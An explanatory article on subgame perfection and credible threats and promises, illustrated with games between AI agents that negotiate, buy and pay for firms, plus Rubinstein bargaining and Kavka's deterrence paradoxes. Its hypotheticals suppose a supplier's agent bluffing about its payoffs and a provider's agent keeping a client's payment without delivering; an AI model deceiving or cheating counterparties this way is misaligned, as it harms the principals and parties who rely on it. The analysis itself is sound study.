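# Subgame perfection and credible threats and promises in sequential interactions between AI systems

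## What makes a threat or a promise credible?

When two parties act in turn, the one that moves later can try to influence the other by announcing in advance how it will respond. The announcement is a threat if the response would harm the other party and a promise if it would benefit them. Game theorists call a threat or promise credible if its maker would prefer to carry it out when the time comes. Much of the thinking on the subject grew out of wage bargaining, price wars and nuclear deterrence. The same questions now arise between AI systems, because people and firms have begun to let AI agents negotiate, order and pay on their behalf.

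### The cut-off game

A firm rents a software service, and AI agents handle the contract on both sides. The supplier's agent asks for a higher price and threatens to end the service if the buyer's agent refuses. If the buyer's agent accepts, the game ends. If it refuses, the supplier's agent either continues the service at the old price or cuts it off.

```
Buyer
 |-- accept the price rise ............. (2, 5)
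 |-- refuse --> Supplier
                 |-- continue .......... (5, 2)
                 |-- cut off ........... (0, 0)
```

This diagram is a game tree. Each branching point belongs to the player that moves there, each branch is an action that player can take, and each path ends in a pair of payoffs, the buyer's first and the supplier's second. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. If the supplier enjoyed punishing stubborn customers, its payoff at "cut off" would be higher than 0, and this would be a different game. The payoffs belong to the two firms, which are the principals the agents act for. For now, we assume that each agent wants exactly what its principal wants.

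If the buyer refuses, the supplier gets 2 by continuing to supply and 0 by cutting the buyer off. The threat is not credible because the supplier would lose 2 by carrying it out. A buyer's agent that works this out refuses, keeps the old price and gets 5.

That reasoning looks simple, but the best-known solution concept in game theory does not rule out the threat. To see why, we need the notion of a strategy, which is a complete plan for what a player does at every point where it might have to move, including points that play never reaches. The buyer has two strategies, to accept or to refuse. The supplier also has two, to continue or to cut off after a refusal, and it has one of these plans even if the buyer accepts and the supplier never gets to move. Plans for unreached points matter because a threat is a plan for a situation that the threatener hopes will not arise.

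| | Supplier plans to continue after a refusal | Supplier plans to cut off after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer accepts** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Buyer refuses** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium, which takes its name from the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. The cut-off game has two in which neither player randomises. In one of them the buyer refuses and the supplier continues: the buyer would drop from 5 to 2 by accepting, and the supplier from 2 to 0 by cutting off. In the other the buyer accepts and the supplier plans to cut off. Given that plan, the buyer gets 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing, so it accepts. Given that the buyer accepts, the supplier gets 5 whatever it plans to do after a refusal, because no refusal comes. (The remaining two cells are unstable. A buyer that accepts although the supplier would continue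 could gain 3 by refusing, and if a refusal meets a cut-off, either side could gain 2 by giving way.)

So the buyer's plan to accept and the supplier's plan to cut off a buyer that refuses form a Nash equilibrium, even though the supplier would lose 2 by cutting off the buyer. A Nash equilibrium requires only that neither player can gain by changing its plan while the other's stays fixed, and the supplier loses nothing by planning a cut-off if the buyer accepts. Subgame perfection is stricter because it also requires this at points that play does not reach.

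The same pattern appears in an old argument about monopolies. In the version in Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information* (2005), an incumbent firm earns 300 while it is alone in its market, and it threatens a price war against any newcomer. Entry costs 10. If the incumbent shares the market, each firm takes 50, which leaves the newcomer 40. If it fights, the incumbent gets 0 and the newcomer loses its 10. It is a Nash equilibrium for the newcomer to stay out and the incumbent to plan to fight any entry, even though fighting would lose the incumbent 50. Rasmusen points out that this equilibrium is fragile, because the incumbent is indifferent between fighting and sharing only while it is certain that nobody will enter. The smallest chance of entry by mistake makes sharing the better plan. The cut-off game works the same way. If the buyer's agent refuses by mistake one time in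 a thousand, the plan to cut off gives the supplier 0.002 less on average than the plan to continue, with no offsetting gain.

A threat's credibility is separate from whether the other side believes it. A buyer's agent may not know the supplier's payoffs, or may have met suppliers that cut customers off out of habit. Suppose it puts the probability of a cut-off at *q* if it refuses. Refusing then yields 5(1 − *q*) on average, while accepting yields a certain 2, so the agent should accept once *q* exceeds 0.6, even if it is not certain that the supplier would cut it off.

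The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) derived the general form of this threshold in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, while studying threats that the threatener carries out only with some probability. The threat works if that probability is above 1/(1 + *X*), where *X* is the target's loss from being punished instead of giving in, divided by its gain from defying the threat unpunished. In the cut-off game *X* is 2/3, so the threshold is again 0.6.

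### The advance-payment game

A client's agent wants a job done, and a provider's agent offers to do it if the client pays 4 first. The job is worth 7 to the client and costs the provider 2. If the client does not pay, both get 0. If it pays and the provider delivers, the client gains 3 (7 minus 4) and the provider gains 2 (4 minus 2). If it pays and the provider keeps the money without doing the work, the client loses 4 and the provider gains 4.

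| | Provider plans to deliver after payment | Provider plans to keep the money |
|---|---|---|
| **Client pays** | 3, 2 | −4, 4 |
| **Client does not pay** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Once the provider has the money, it ends up with 2 if it delivers and 4 if it keeps the money without delivering, so its promise to deliver is not credible. A client's agent that sees this does not pay, so the job is not done and the surplus of 5 it would have created is lost. Paying makes sense only if the client thinks the probability of delivery is above 4/7, or about 57 percent.

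In this game, unlike the cut-off game, the Nash test is enough to rule out the empty promise. It is not a Nash equilibrium for the client to pay and the provider to deliver in return, because the provider would gain 2 by switching to not delivering. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, the client keeps its money. The two games differ because a successful promise leads to the point where its maker must act, while a successful threat prevents that point from being reached. Once the client pays, the provider must do something it would rather not do. The temptation to break the promise is therefore on the path of play, where the Nash test can detect it.

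The two games also differ in who loses from the lack of credibility. When the supplier's threat fails because the buyer sees through it, the outcome moves from (2, 5) to (5, 2), and the buyer gains the 3 that the supplier loses. The supplier's inability to make a credible threat protects the buyer. When the provider's promise fails because the client sees through it, the outcome moves from (3, 2) to (0, 0), and both are worse off. Because the provider is free to keep the money, it loses the 2 it would have earned. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, illustrates this with the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. No firm wants to be sued, but one that can't be sued has a hard time borrowing money or signing a contract.

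Both players in the advance-payment game would welcome a way to make the announcement credible, but in the cut-off game only the supplier would. This doesn't mean that credible promises are good and credible threats are bad in general. Most people, for example, are glad if thieves believe a threat to prosecute theft.

Schelling also pointed out that any excess in a promise is wasted, because whoever makes the promise must carry it out if it succeeds. If the provider offers a year of free maintenance that the client did not need in order to agree, it still has to supply the maintenance. A threatener has to act only if the threat fails, so making the threat larger adds no burden when it succeeds. If the supplier threatens to delete the buyer's stored data as well as cut off the service, and the buyer gives in, the supplier has to do neither. But a threat can fail because the target did not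 understand it or cannot comply, and Schelling counts the chance of such failures as a reason to keep threats moderate. The target may also ignore a very large threat because it seems too awful to be real.

### "This will hurt you more than it hurts me"

Whether a threat is credible depends on the threatener's own payoffs. Schelling argued against the common intuition, which he found in a game theory textbook by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, that a threat is plausible if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the threatener. In the cut-off game, cutting off the buyer after a refusal takes the buyer from 5 to 0 and the supplier from 2 to 0. This appears to hurt the buyer much more, but the threat is not credible because the supplier gets 0 if it cuts the buyer off and 2 if it doesn't.

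Rasmusen makes the same point with nuisance lawsuits, in which a plaintiff with a hopeless case sues in the hope that the defendant will pay to be rid of it. If going to trial costs the plaintiff more than it can expect to win there, it will drop the case when the defendant refuses to settle, and the defendant, foreseeing this, refuses. It makes no difference if the defendant's legal costs would be many times the plaintiff's. (Rasmusen goes on to show that a plaintiff who has paid its lawyer in advance, with no refund, is in a different position. The trial then costs it nothing extra.)

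A threat can work even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target, if the target believes that the threatener has arranged to have no choice but to follow through. Such arrangements are called commitment devices, and much of Schelling's work is about them.

### Threats, warnings, bluffs and mere talk

In ordinary speech, "threat" covers several kinds of statement that work differently in a game. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling used the word only for an announcement that one will do something one would plainly prefer not to do if the occasion arose. If the speaker would do it anyway, he called it a warning. In his example, a householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would have every reason to call them. A householder who says he will shoot is making a threat.

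A supplier whose costs had risen so far that it lost money at the old price would be in the householder's position. It would stop the service if the buyer refused to pay more, whether or not it had announced this. Schelling notes that a warning can benefit both sides by preventing an outcome that neither wants, so the supplier helps the buyer by giving one in time. The warning may still fail, because a supplier that was making good money would say the same thing about its costs, and the buyer may not believe the one telling the truth.

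*Threats and Coercive Diplomacy* draws a similar distinction using the philosophy of language. A threat combines two kinds of speech act, in which speakers commit themselves to a course of action and try to get the hearer to do something. A warning is a different kind of speech act.

Schelling's narrow use of "threat" never fully caught on, and he had used the word more broadly himself four years earlier. In his 1956 essay, it includes cases where the speaker merely communicates its own incentives, such as a firm announcing that it will match a competitor's price cut. Later writers mostly kept the broad meaning. In *Credible Commitments*, for instance, a threat is a pledge to impose costs on an opponent who acts against one's wishes, regardless of what the speaker would prefer to do. In this broad sense, Schelling's warnings are threats that are credible from the start, and his threats are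 ones that need something added to become credible.

Bluffing is a third case, and it depends on the other side not knowing the payoffs. The supplier's agent might claim that another customer is waiting to take over the capacity, so it would lose nothing by cutting the buyer off. This bluff would fail if the buyer's agent knew the true payoffs in the tree above. Schelling observes that honest speakers have an advantage because it is easier to prove something true than something false. For example, a firm with high costs can prove it by opening its audited books, but a firm that is lying about its costs would be exposed by doing so.

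Talk that doesn't change the payoffs doesn't make a threat or promise credible. Suppose that in the cut-off game the supplier's agent may send any message it likes before the buyer decides. The payoffs stay the same, so after a refusal the supplier still compares 2 with 0, and a buyer's agent that knows the payoffs has no reason to read the message. Rasmusen makes the same point about the monopolist. If it could announce a price war, the newcomer would ignore the announcement. This is why Schelling wrote that talk is no substitute for moves. A move incurs a loss or a risk, or closes off an option, so it can change what the speaker will later want to do, which a message alone usually can't.

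Talk alone usually doesn't make a promise credible, but it does when the parties want the same thing. Two people who settle on a restaurant after disagreeing about where to meet for dinner need nobody to enforce the agreement, because neither wants to sit alone somewhere else. AI agents that must pick the same delivery slot share an interest in the same way, but the supplier and the buyer do not, and neither do the provider and the client once the client has paid.

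Schelling doubted that there was a sharp line between threats and promises. A threat to harm the other side unless it complies has little force without an assurance that it won't be harmed if it does. Spies do not turn themselves in merely because the state threatens to hunt them without mercy; the state also has to promise immunity to those who come forward. In the cut-off game, the supplier doesn't need to give this assurance, because the game ends when the buyer accepts. A real supplier could collect the higher price and demand more a month later, and a buyer's agent that expected this would have less reason to give in the first time.

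### Agents that bargain and buy

None of this was written with software in mind, and for a long time it had little to do with software because programs did not negotiate, but that has changed quickly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* experiment in December 2025, agents based on its Claude model spent a week trading the belongings of employees in the company's San Francisco office, with $100 to spend for each employee. The agents made 186 deals. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, so no agent faced the provider's choice of whether to deliver.

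Firms have more at stake. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, notes that once a firm authorises an agent based on a language model to negotiate, the agent's offers and acceptances directly set the terms of the contract. It also notes that automation extends bargaining to suppliers with which it would be impractical for a firm to negotiate one by one, so a systematic error repeats across all of them. An agent that gives in to empty threats would make such an error, and at the payoffs of the cut-off game its principal would lose 3 each time.

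Agents have also begun to pay for purchases. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026) describes the 2026 holiday season as the first in which shopping agents complete purchases themselves. People still oversee most of these payments. *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a wallet for ChatGPT's agents in the United States on 13 November 2026, and that users have to confirm each transaction. Walmart has announced that customers may let an agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, without asking. Such a limit caps what a customer can lose to a seller that takes the money and does not deliver, but the seller would still gain by keeping the money.

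## How does the test of subgame perfection work?

The cut-off game has a Nash equilibrium in which the buyer gives in to a threat that the supplier would not carry out. In 1965, Reinhard Selten found a way to exclude such equilibria. He required the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every part of the game that can stand on its own, including the parts that play never reaches.

Selten originally called an equilibrium that passes this test "perfect". In 1975, in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, he judged the name premature because the definition did not remove every difficulty with the parts of a game that play does not reach. He kept the test, renamed the equilibria that pass it "subgame perfect", and added a stricter test.

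### Which parts of a game can stand alone

To apply the test we have to keep track of what each player knows when it moves. An information set is a group of points in the game tree that the player about to move cannot tell apart. If the player knows everything that has happened, its information set holds just one point. A subgame is a part of the tree that meets three conditions:

1. It starts at a single point, where the player about to move knows everything that has happened.
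2. It contains everything that can follow from that point.
3. It does not split an information set. If it contains one of several points that a player cannot tell apart, it contains all of them.

The payoffs at the ends of the branches stay the same. If a part of the tree broke the third condition, a player inside it might not know whether it was inside, and nobody could work out that player's best move without considering the rest of the tree. The whole game meets all the conditions, so it is a subgame of itself. Many game theorists call the smaller subgames proper subgames.

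The cut-off game has one proper subgame, which starts when the buyer refuses and contains only the supplier's choice. The advance-payment game also has one, which starts once the client has paid.

A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. In symbols, let *s*\* be the set of strategies and let *u*ᵢ(*s* | *h*) be player *i*'s payoff if play starts at the beginning of subgame *h* and follows *s* from there. Then *s*\* is subgame perfect if

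*u*ᵢ(*s*\*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ | *h*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*\*₋ᵢ | *h*)

for every player *i*, every subgame *h* and every other strategy *s*ᵢ that player *i* could use. The subscript −*i* stands for all the players except *i*. If we checked this only for the whole game, we would be back at Nash equilibrium.

In the cut-off game, the buyer's plan to accept and the supplier's plan to cut off pass the check for the whole game but fail it in the subgame after a refusal, where the supplier would gain 2 by continuing instead of cutting off.

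The test of subgame perfection rules out less in the advance-payment game, because the client doesn't pay in any Nash equilibrium. But the Nash test still allows more than one plan for the provider. If the provider planned to deliver with a probability of one half, the client would still do better not to pay, and without a payment the provider would lose nothing by having that plan. The same holds for any probability up to 4/7. In the subgame after payment, though, any chance of delivery costs the provider money, so the only plan that passes there is to keep the payment and never deliver.

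### Backward induction

In a finite game in which everyone sees all earlier moves, there is a mechanical way to find the subgame-perfect equilibria. Game theorists call it backward induction:

1. Find the points where every available action ends the game.
2. At each of them, pick the action that gives the player moving there the highest payoff, and write it down.
3. Erase the choice from the tree and put the payoffs it leads to in its place.
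4. Repeat with the shorter tree until the first move is settled.
5. Put together the actions written down for each player. They are its strategy.

In the cut-off game the supplier moves last. It gets 2 by continuing and 0 by cutting off, so we write down "continue" and replace its move with the resulting payoffs, (5, 2). The buyer now gets 5 by refusing and 2 by accepting, so it refuses, and the result is "refuse, continue".

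In the advance-payment game, the provider moves last. It gets 4 by keeping the money and 2 by delivering, so we record "keep" as its choice and replace its move with the payoffs (−4, 4). The client would then get −4 by paying and 0 by not paying, so it does not pay, and both get 0.

The procedure always produces an answer in such games. The textbook chapter *Subgame Perfection* proves this by induction on the size of the tree. If every branch after the first move already has a solution, the first mover only needs to choose the branch that is best for it. Chess is a finite game under the rule that a third repetition of a position is a draw, so either White can force a win, or Black can, or both can force at least a draw. Nobody knows which, because the tree is too large to work through.

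If no player is indifferent between any two outcomes, as in both of our games, the answer is also unique. Ties can produce more than one answer. Suppose an agent proposes how to split two identical software licences with a second agent, and a refusal leaves both with none. If the second agent is offered nothing, it gets nothing whether it accepts or refuses. If it would accept, the proposer keeps both licences. If it would refuse, the proposer does better by offering one. Both outcomes are subgame perfect, so a threat can pass the test when its maker would do equally well by carrying it out or backing down.

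### How much belief an empty threat needs

Under backward induction, the buyer is certain what the supplier will do. A real buyer's agent may be unsure, but as we have seen, it has reason to accept the price rise only if it thinks the chance of a cut-off is at least 3/5.

The supplier therefore does not have to threaten to cut the buyer off with certainty. In a range of Nash equilibria, the buyer accepts and the supplier plans to answer a refusal with a cut-off with some probability between 3/5 and 1. Subgame perfection excludes all of them because, after a refusal, each percentage point of cut-off probability lowers the supplier's expected payoff by 0.02.

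The threshold of 3/5 is what the buyer gives up by accepting (5 − 2) divided by what it loses if the supplier cuts it off (5 − 0). A smaller demand would lower the threshold. If the price rise left the buyer with 4 instead of 2, believing there was a one-in-five chance of losing the service would be enough to make it pay. So an empty threat is most likely to work when the demand is small, and a buyer's agent that gives in whenever the stakes look small is the easiest to exploit.

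### Checking one move at a time

The definition of subgame perfection requires comparing a player's strategy with every other strategy it could use, and a player with ten yes-or-no decisions has 1,024 strategies. By the one-shot deviation principle, a set of strategies is subgame perfect exactly when no player can gain, at any point where it might move, by changing its action at that point alone and keeping to its strategy everywhere else. For the player with ten decisions, that leaves ten changes to check.

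The principle holds in every game of limited length in which the players see all earlier moves. It also holds in many games without an end. Manea (2016), in *Single-Deviation Principle and Bargaining*, proves it for games that are "continuous at infinity", which means that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to anyone's payoff. Games in which players discount the future at a steady rate usually meet this condition.

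The proof undoes a deviation step by step. Suppose a player could gain by departing from its strategy at many points. Because the distant future hardly matters, it would keep more than half of that gain if it returned to its strategy after some late date. A change at a single point never helps, so the player loses nothing by also returning to its strategy at the last point where it still departs. The same reasoning applies to each earlier point in turn, until no departure remains. The player would then be following its original strategy and still have more than half of the gain, which is impossible.

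Without continuity at infinity, the principle can fail. Imagine an agent that decides every day whether to go on or stop for good, and receives 1 if it goes on forever and 0 if it ever stops. Suppose it plans to stop on every day it reaches. If it goes on today and then returns to its plan, it stops tomorrow and still gets 0. Changing its decision on a single day therefore doesn't help, even though it would get 1 by going on forever.

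### Bargaining without a last round

The cut-off game allows one demand and one answer, but negotiators can usually make counteroffers. If nobody has set a last round, backward induction can't be used because there is no final round to start from. Ariel Rubinstein solved a game of this kind in 1982.

Two agents divide a surplus of 1. Agent 1 proposes a division, which agent 2 accepts or refuses. If agent 2 refuses, it makes a proposal in the next round, and the agents keep alternating, with no limit on the number of rounds, until one accepts. If they never agree, both get nothing. A share received one round later is worth only *d*₁ times as much to agent 1 as the same share now, and *d*₂ times as much to agent 2. These discount factors lie between 0 and 1, and a more patient agent has a higher factor.

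Let *x* be the share that agent 1 keeps whenever it proposes, and *y* the share that agent 2 keeps whenever it proposes. If agent 2 refuses today, it will keep *y* in the next round, which is worth *d*₂*y* to it now. It therefore accepts any offer of at least *d*₂*y*, and agent 1 has no reason to offer more. The same reasoning applies when agent 2 proposes, so

1 − *x* = *d*₂*y*  and  1 − *y* = *d*₁*x*.

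Putting the second equation into the first gives *x* = 1 − *d*₂(1 − *d*₁*x*), and solving for *x* gives the first proposer's share:

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

With *d*₁ = 0.9 and *d*₂ = 0.8, agent 1 keeps 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71, and offers the remaining 0.29, which agent 2 accepts at once. If agent 2 made the first proposal instead, it would keep about 0.36 and agent 1 would get 0.64. Going first thus raises agent 1's share by about 0.07, and most of agent 1's advantage comes from being more patient. If both agents have the same discount factor *d*, the first proposer gets 1/(1 + *d*), which approaches one half as *d* approaches 1.

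These strategies satisfy the one-shot deviation principle, so they are subgame perfect. But the game has many other Nash equilibria. *Binding Agreements I* (Ray, 2006) shows that any division can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium in which both agents always propose that division and refuse anything less than their share of it.

Suppose agent 2 insists on half in this way. If agent 1 believes the threat, it offers half. But if agent 1 offered 0.45 instead, agent 2's plan would be to refuse and get 0.5 in the next round, which is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 to it now. Agent 2 does better to take the 0.45, so its threat to hold out for half is not credible.

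The same kind of reasoning excludes every other division. After a refusal, agent 2 can at best get the whole surplus one round later, which is worth 0.8, so it accepts anything above 0.8 now. This means that agent 1 can secure about 0.2 whenever it proposes. When agent 2 proposes, agent 1 then refuses anything below 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, because it can do better by waiting. Agent 2 can therefore keep at most 0.82 as proposer, which lowers what it can hope for from refusing, and the argument starts again. Manea proves uniqueness by repeating these steps. With our numbers they go as follows:

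| Step | Agent 2 accepts any offer above | Agent 1 secures as proposer | Agent 1 refuses any offer below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

A similar argument from the other side shows that agent 1 can't get more than 0.71 either. (Rubinstein's original proof was difficult. Rasmusen (2001) credits an easier one to John Sutton.) Agent 2 can credibly threaten to refuse anything below 0.29, because waiting for its own turn to propose is worth 0.29 to it. It can't credibly hold out for more than that.

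*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still uses the model, and has language models compute equilibria of bargaining games. But the model's sharp prediction depends on several assumptions, one of which is that offers can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose shares come in whole hundredths and both discount factors are 0.99. An agent that insists on half and is offered 0.49 can refuse and receive half in the next round, which is worth 0.495 now. Refusing is better, so the threat to hold out for half passes the test, and many other divisions pass in the same way. Software agents that exchange offers within seconds and quote prices in cents could easily be in this position, since waiting another round may cost them less than a cent.

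The number of bargainers also matters. Ray describes a construction by Herrero and Shaked for three or more agents, in which the first to refuse an offer makes the next one. With three agents, the plan is for one of them to take everything and the others to accept. If the proposer offers a different division, an agent offered half or less refuses and takes everything in the next round. When the discount factor is above one half, taking everything a round later is worth more than the offer, so the refusal is credible. Since anyone who departs from the plan can end up with nothing, the agents can sustain many different divisions, including wasteful ones.

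Busch and Wen (1995), in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, found that there can also be more than one subgame-perfect equilibrium with only two parties, if they play another game with each other in the rounds when they disagree. For example, a supplier and a buyer might keep trading under the old contract while they negotiate the new one.

### When a player cannot see what happened

The examples so far suggest that the test, if anything, rejects too many threats. It can also accept threats it should reject, as a trivial change to the cut-off game shows. Suppose the buyer's agent can decline the price rise through a web form or by e-mail. The payoffs are the same either way, and the supplier's agent learns only that the buyer declined.

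```
Buyer
 |-- accept the price rise .............. (2, 5)
 |-- decline by web form --+
 |                         +--> Supplier (sees only "declined")
 |-- decline by e-mail ----+      |-- continue ... (5, 2)
                                  |-- cut off .... (0, 0)
```

Nothing of substance has changed, but the supplier now moves at an information set with two points, and no subgame can start there. Starting at either point would break the first condition, because the supplier does not know that it is at that point, and would also split the information set. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. The buyer's plan to accept and the supplier's plan to cut off therefore pass the test, although the supplier would still lose 2 by cutting off.

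Rasmusen notes that in games where some players know more than others, the whole game is often the only subgame, and subgame perfection then rules out no Nash equilibria. Hidden moves are common between AI agents too, since each usually sees only the other's messages, not what the other did before sending them.

Selten's stricter test of 1975 deals with the problem by supposing that players sometimes make mistakes. At every information set, a player's hand may tremble, so the player takes each possible action with at least some tiny probability. Play can then reach every point in the tree. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if, for at least one way of shrinking the errors to zero, the games with errors have equilibria that get arbitrarily close to it.

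In the game with two ways to decline, as in the original cut-off game, if there is even the slightest chance that the buyer declines by mistake, the supplier prefers to plan on continuing. A buyer that expects this prefers to decline, so the equilibrium with the empty threat fails.

Selten showed that every finite game has at least one trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, provided that the players never forget what they knew or did. Every such equilibrium is subgame perfect, but some subgame-perfect equilibria are not trembling-hand perfect. He also recommended analysing a game as if a separate agent made the decision at each information set, because an ordinary table of complete strategies does not show whether an equilibrium is subgame perfect.

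The stricter test can rule out the outcome that the players would like best. In an example of Rasmusen's, Smith can stay out of a game or enter, and if he enters, Jones chooses between two moves. One move leaves Smith exactly as well off as staying out, and the other leaves him worse off. Jones prefers the harmless move, so it is subgame perfect for Smith to enter. But if there is any chance that Jones will make the other move by mistake, Smith does better to stay out. Only staying out passes the stricter test, even though Jones would be better off and Smith no worse off if Smith entered and Jones made the harmless move.

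Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, repaired subgame perfection in a different way, by requiring a solution to specify beliefs as well as strategies. For each information set, the beliefs are the probabilities that the player about to move assigns to the points in it. Every decision must be part of a best strategy for the rest of the game, given those beliefs. In the game with two ways to decline, the supplier gets 2 from continuing and 0 from cutting off, whether the buyer used the web form or e-mail, so no belief about which one the buyer used can justify the threat.

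If play reaches an information set with positive probability, the beliefs there must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence. The rule gives no answer for events with probability 0, so Kreps and Wilson borrowed an idea from Selten. They required the beliefs to be the limit of those that Bayes' rule would give if every unplayed action had a small chance of occurring, as that chance shrinks to 0.

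That still allows many different beliefs, and a belief can sometimes make a threat credible. Suppose, in a further variant, that a buyer that declines by e-mail also stops paying its bills. Continuing to serve such a buyer would give the supplier −3 and the buyer 4, after the buyer's legal costs. If the supplier assigns probability *b* to the buyer having declined by e-mail, its expected payoff from continuing is 2(1 − *b*) − 3*b*, or 2 − 5*b*, so it prefers to cut the buyer off when *b* is above 0.4.

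There is now a sequential equilibrium in which the buyer accepts and the supplier, if it saw a refusal, would suspect a non-payer and cut the service. This belief is odd because the buyer never does better by using e-mail than by using the web form, whatever the supplier does. But the buyer never refuses in this equilibrium, so nothing contradicts the belief. Game theorists have proposed further restrictions to exclude such far-fetched beliefs, including one by Grossman and Perry in 1986.

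Even the condition that Kreps and Wilson did impose on beliefs was harder to interpret than they had thought. They claimed that any belief meeting it could also be explained by some alternative set of strategies that the players might have followed, a claim that Kreps and Ramey (1987) corrected in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*.

The choice between the two repairs seldom matters in practice. Blume and Zame showed in 1994 that trembling-hand perfect and sequential equilibria are the same in generic games, meaning all games except those whose payoffs contain an exact coincidence, such as a tie. Smith's choice between entering and staying out depends on such a coincidence. Pimienta and Shen, in *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, prove that in generic games sequential equilibrium is also the same as quasi-perfect equilibrium,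 a close relative of Selten's stricter test.

### What the test takes as given

Subgame perfection assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. If they don't, an empty threat can work because the other player can't tell it from a real one. Suppose that some suppliers have such high costs that serving the buyer at the old price would bring them −1, and that the buyer can't tell them from ordinary suppliers. If the buyer refuses the price rise, a high-cost supplier cuts off the service, while an ordinary one continues. The 3/5 threshold then applies to the share of suppliers with high costs. If the share is at least 3/5, the buyer accepts the price rise from any supplier, including an ordinary one that would not have carried out its threat.

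The order of moves must also be known. If the supplier could set its system to shut down automatically upon a refusal, and the buyer saw this before answering, the supplier would in effect move first. Under backward induction on that new tree, the buyer accepts, because it would get 2 by accepting and 0 by refusing. Rasmusen advises analysts to add such commitments to the tree as earlier moves rather than keep the old tree and tolerate equilibria that fail the test. The analyst then has to state exactly which actions a player can bind itself to and when. If two AI agents' messages cross, they may not agree on who moved first, and then neither can be sure which tree it is in.

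The most contested assumption is that everyone will act rationally after any history, even one that rational players would never have produced. Suppose the client in the advance-payment game could publish a complaint after being cheated, though doing so would lower its own payoff. Backward induction implies that the client would not complain, so the provider would keep the money without delivering, and the client should therefore not pay. If the client pays anyway, the provider has seen it do something the theory ruled out, and must still predict whether it would complain. The client may have made a mistake, may care about things the payoffs leave out, or may not reason by backward induction. A provider that takes either of the last two possibilities seriously might deliver. Subgame perfection does not allow for this, because it requires the provider to keep expecting that the client will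 not complain.

Reny (1992), in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, finds it hard to justify rational play in a subgame that players can reach only by playing irrationally, so he proposes a weaker requirement. The difficulty is greater in long games such as the centipede and the chain-store game, where backward induction may require a player to expect rational play from an opponent that has already played irrationally many times in a row.

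## Can it be rational to carry out a threat or promise that no longer pays?

Under subgame perfection, a decision depends only on what can still follow from it. Having made a threat gives the supplier no reason to carry it out after a refusal, and having made a promise gives the provider no reason to keep it once it has been paid. Most game theorists take this for granted. Some philosophers and decision theorists think this reasoning is a mistake, because players who use it can end up with less than players who don't.

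### The argument for judging each act when it comes

For the cut-off game, the reasoning behind the test goes like this:

1. Once the buyer has refused, nothing the supplier does can change the refusal.
2. A rational player chooses among its options only by comparing what will follow from each of them.
3. After a refusal, the supplier gets 2 if it continues and 0 if it cuts the buyer off.
4. Therefore a rational supplier continues.

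A rational supplier would cut the buyer off only if doing so was in its interest at that point. By the same argument, a rational provider would keep the client's money.

The first premise is hard to deny as a causal claim. But the buyer may have refused because it correctly predicted that the supplier would back down. In that case, the supplier's decision is connected to the buyer's earlier refusal, even though it did not cause it.

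The argument depends mostly on the second premise. We apply the same rule to sunk costs when we say that a firm that has spent a million on a failing project should ask only what finishing it would cost and bring in from now on. A more direct argument for the premise compares the supplier whose threat has failed with another that never threatened anyone and has to choose between 2 and 0. The second supplier should obviously take the 2. The first faces the same two options with the same results, so it is hard to see why its past should make it choose differently. Philosophers call this principle separability.

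The third premise holds only if the payoffs include everything the supplier cares about, as we have assumed so far.

### When an intention pays but the act does not

The argument leads to an awkward result when an intention has effects of its own. Nuclear deterrence is the standard case. *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon, 1996) describes an influential school of strategists in the 1950s who conceded that a full-scale nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but still relied on the threat of one.

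Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent an attack only if it really intends to retaliate, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and might even destroy the human race. He draws three conclusions that sound absurd but are hard to avoid:

- It can be right to form the intention to do something that it would be wrong to do.
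- A rational and morally good agent can't form this intention, because it knows that it would have conclusive reasons not to act on it.
- It can therefore be right for such an agent to corrupt itself, for example through a re-education programme that changes its values until it is able to form the intention.

Kavka's explanation is that an intention is both the end of one act, forming it, and the start of another, carrying it out. Normally the same reasons support both acts. In deterrence, forming the intention prevents an attack, while carrying it out only adds to the harm. His paradoxes are about morality, but the supplier has the same problem with money. It would gain 3 if the buyer believed it intended to cut off the service, but would lose 2 by cutting it off.

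Kavka (1983), *The Toxin Puzzle*, describes a case without threats or moral questions. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner checks your intention, and the money reaches your account hours before you are due to drink. You are free to change your mind once you have the money. The contract rules out hypnosis, side bets and anything else that would give you an independent reason to drink.

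You would gladly drink the toxin for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will only make you ill. You can see this in advance, so at midnight you can't intend to drink. Kavka concludes that our reasons for acting limit what we can intend, just as evidence limits what we can believe.

A provider whose client can read its intentions is in much the same position. It receives the payment of 4 if it intends to deliver, and after that, delivering costs it 2 and gains it nothing. If it accepts the second premise and knows that it does, it can't sincerely promise to deliver.

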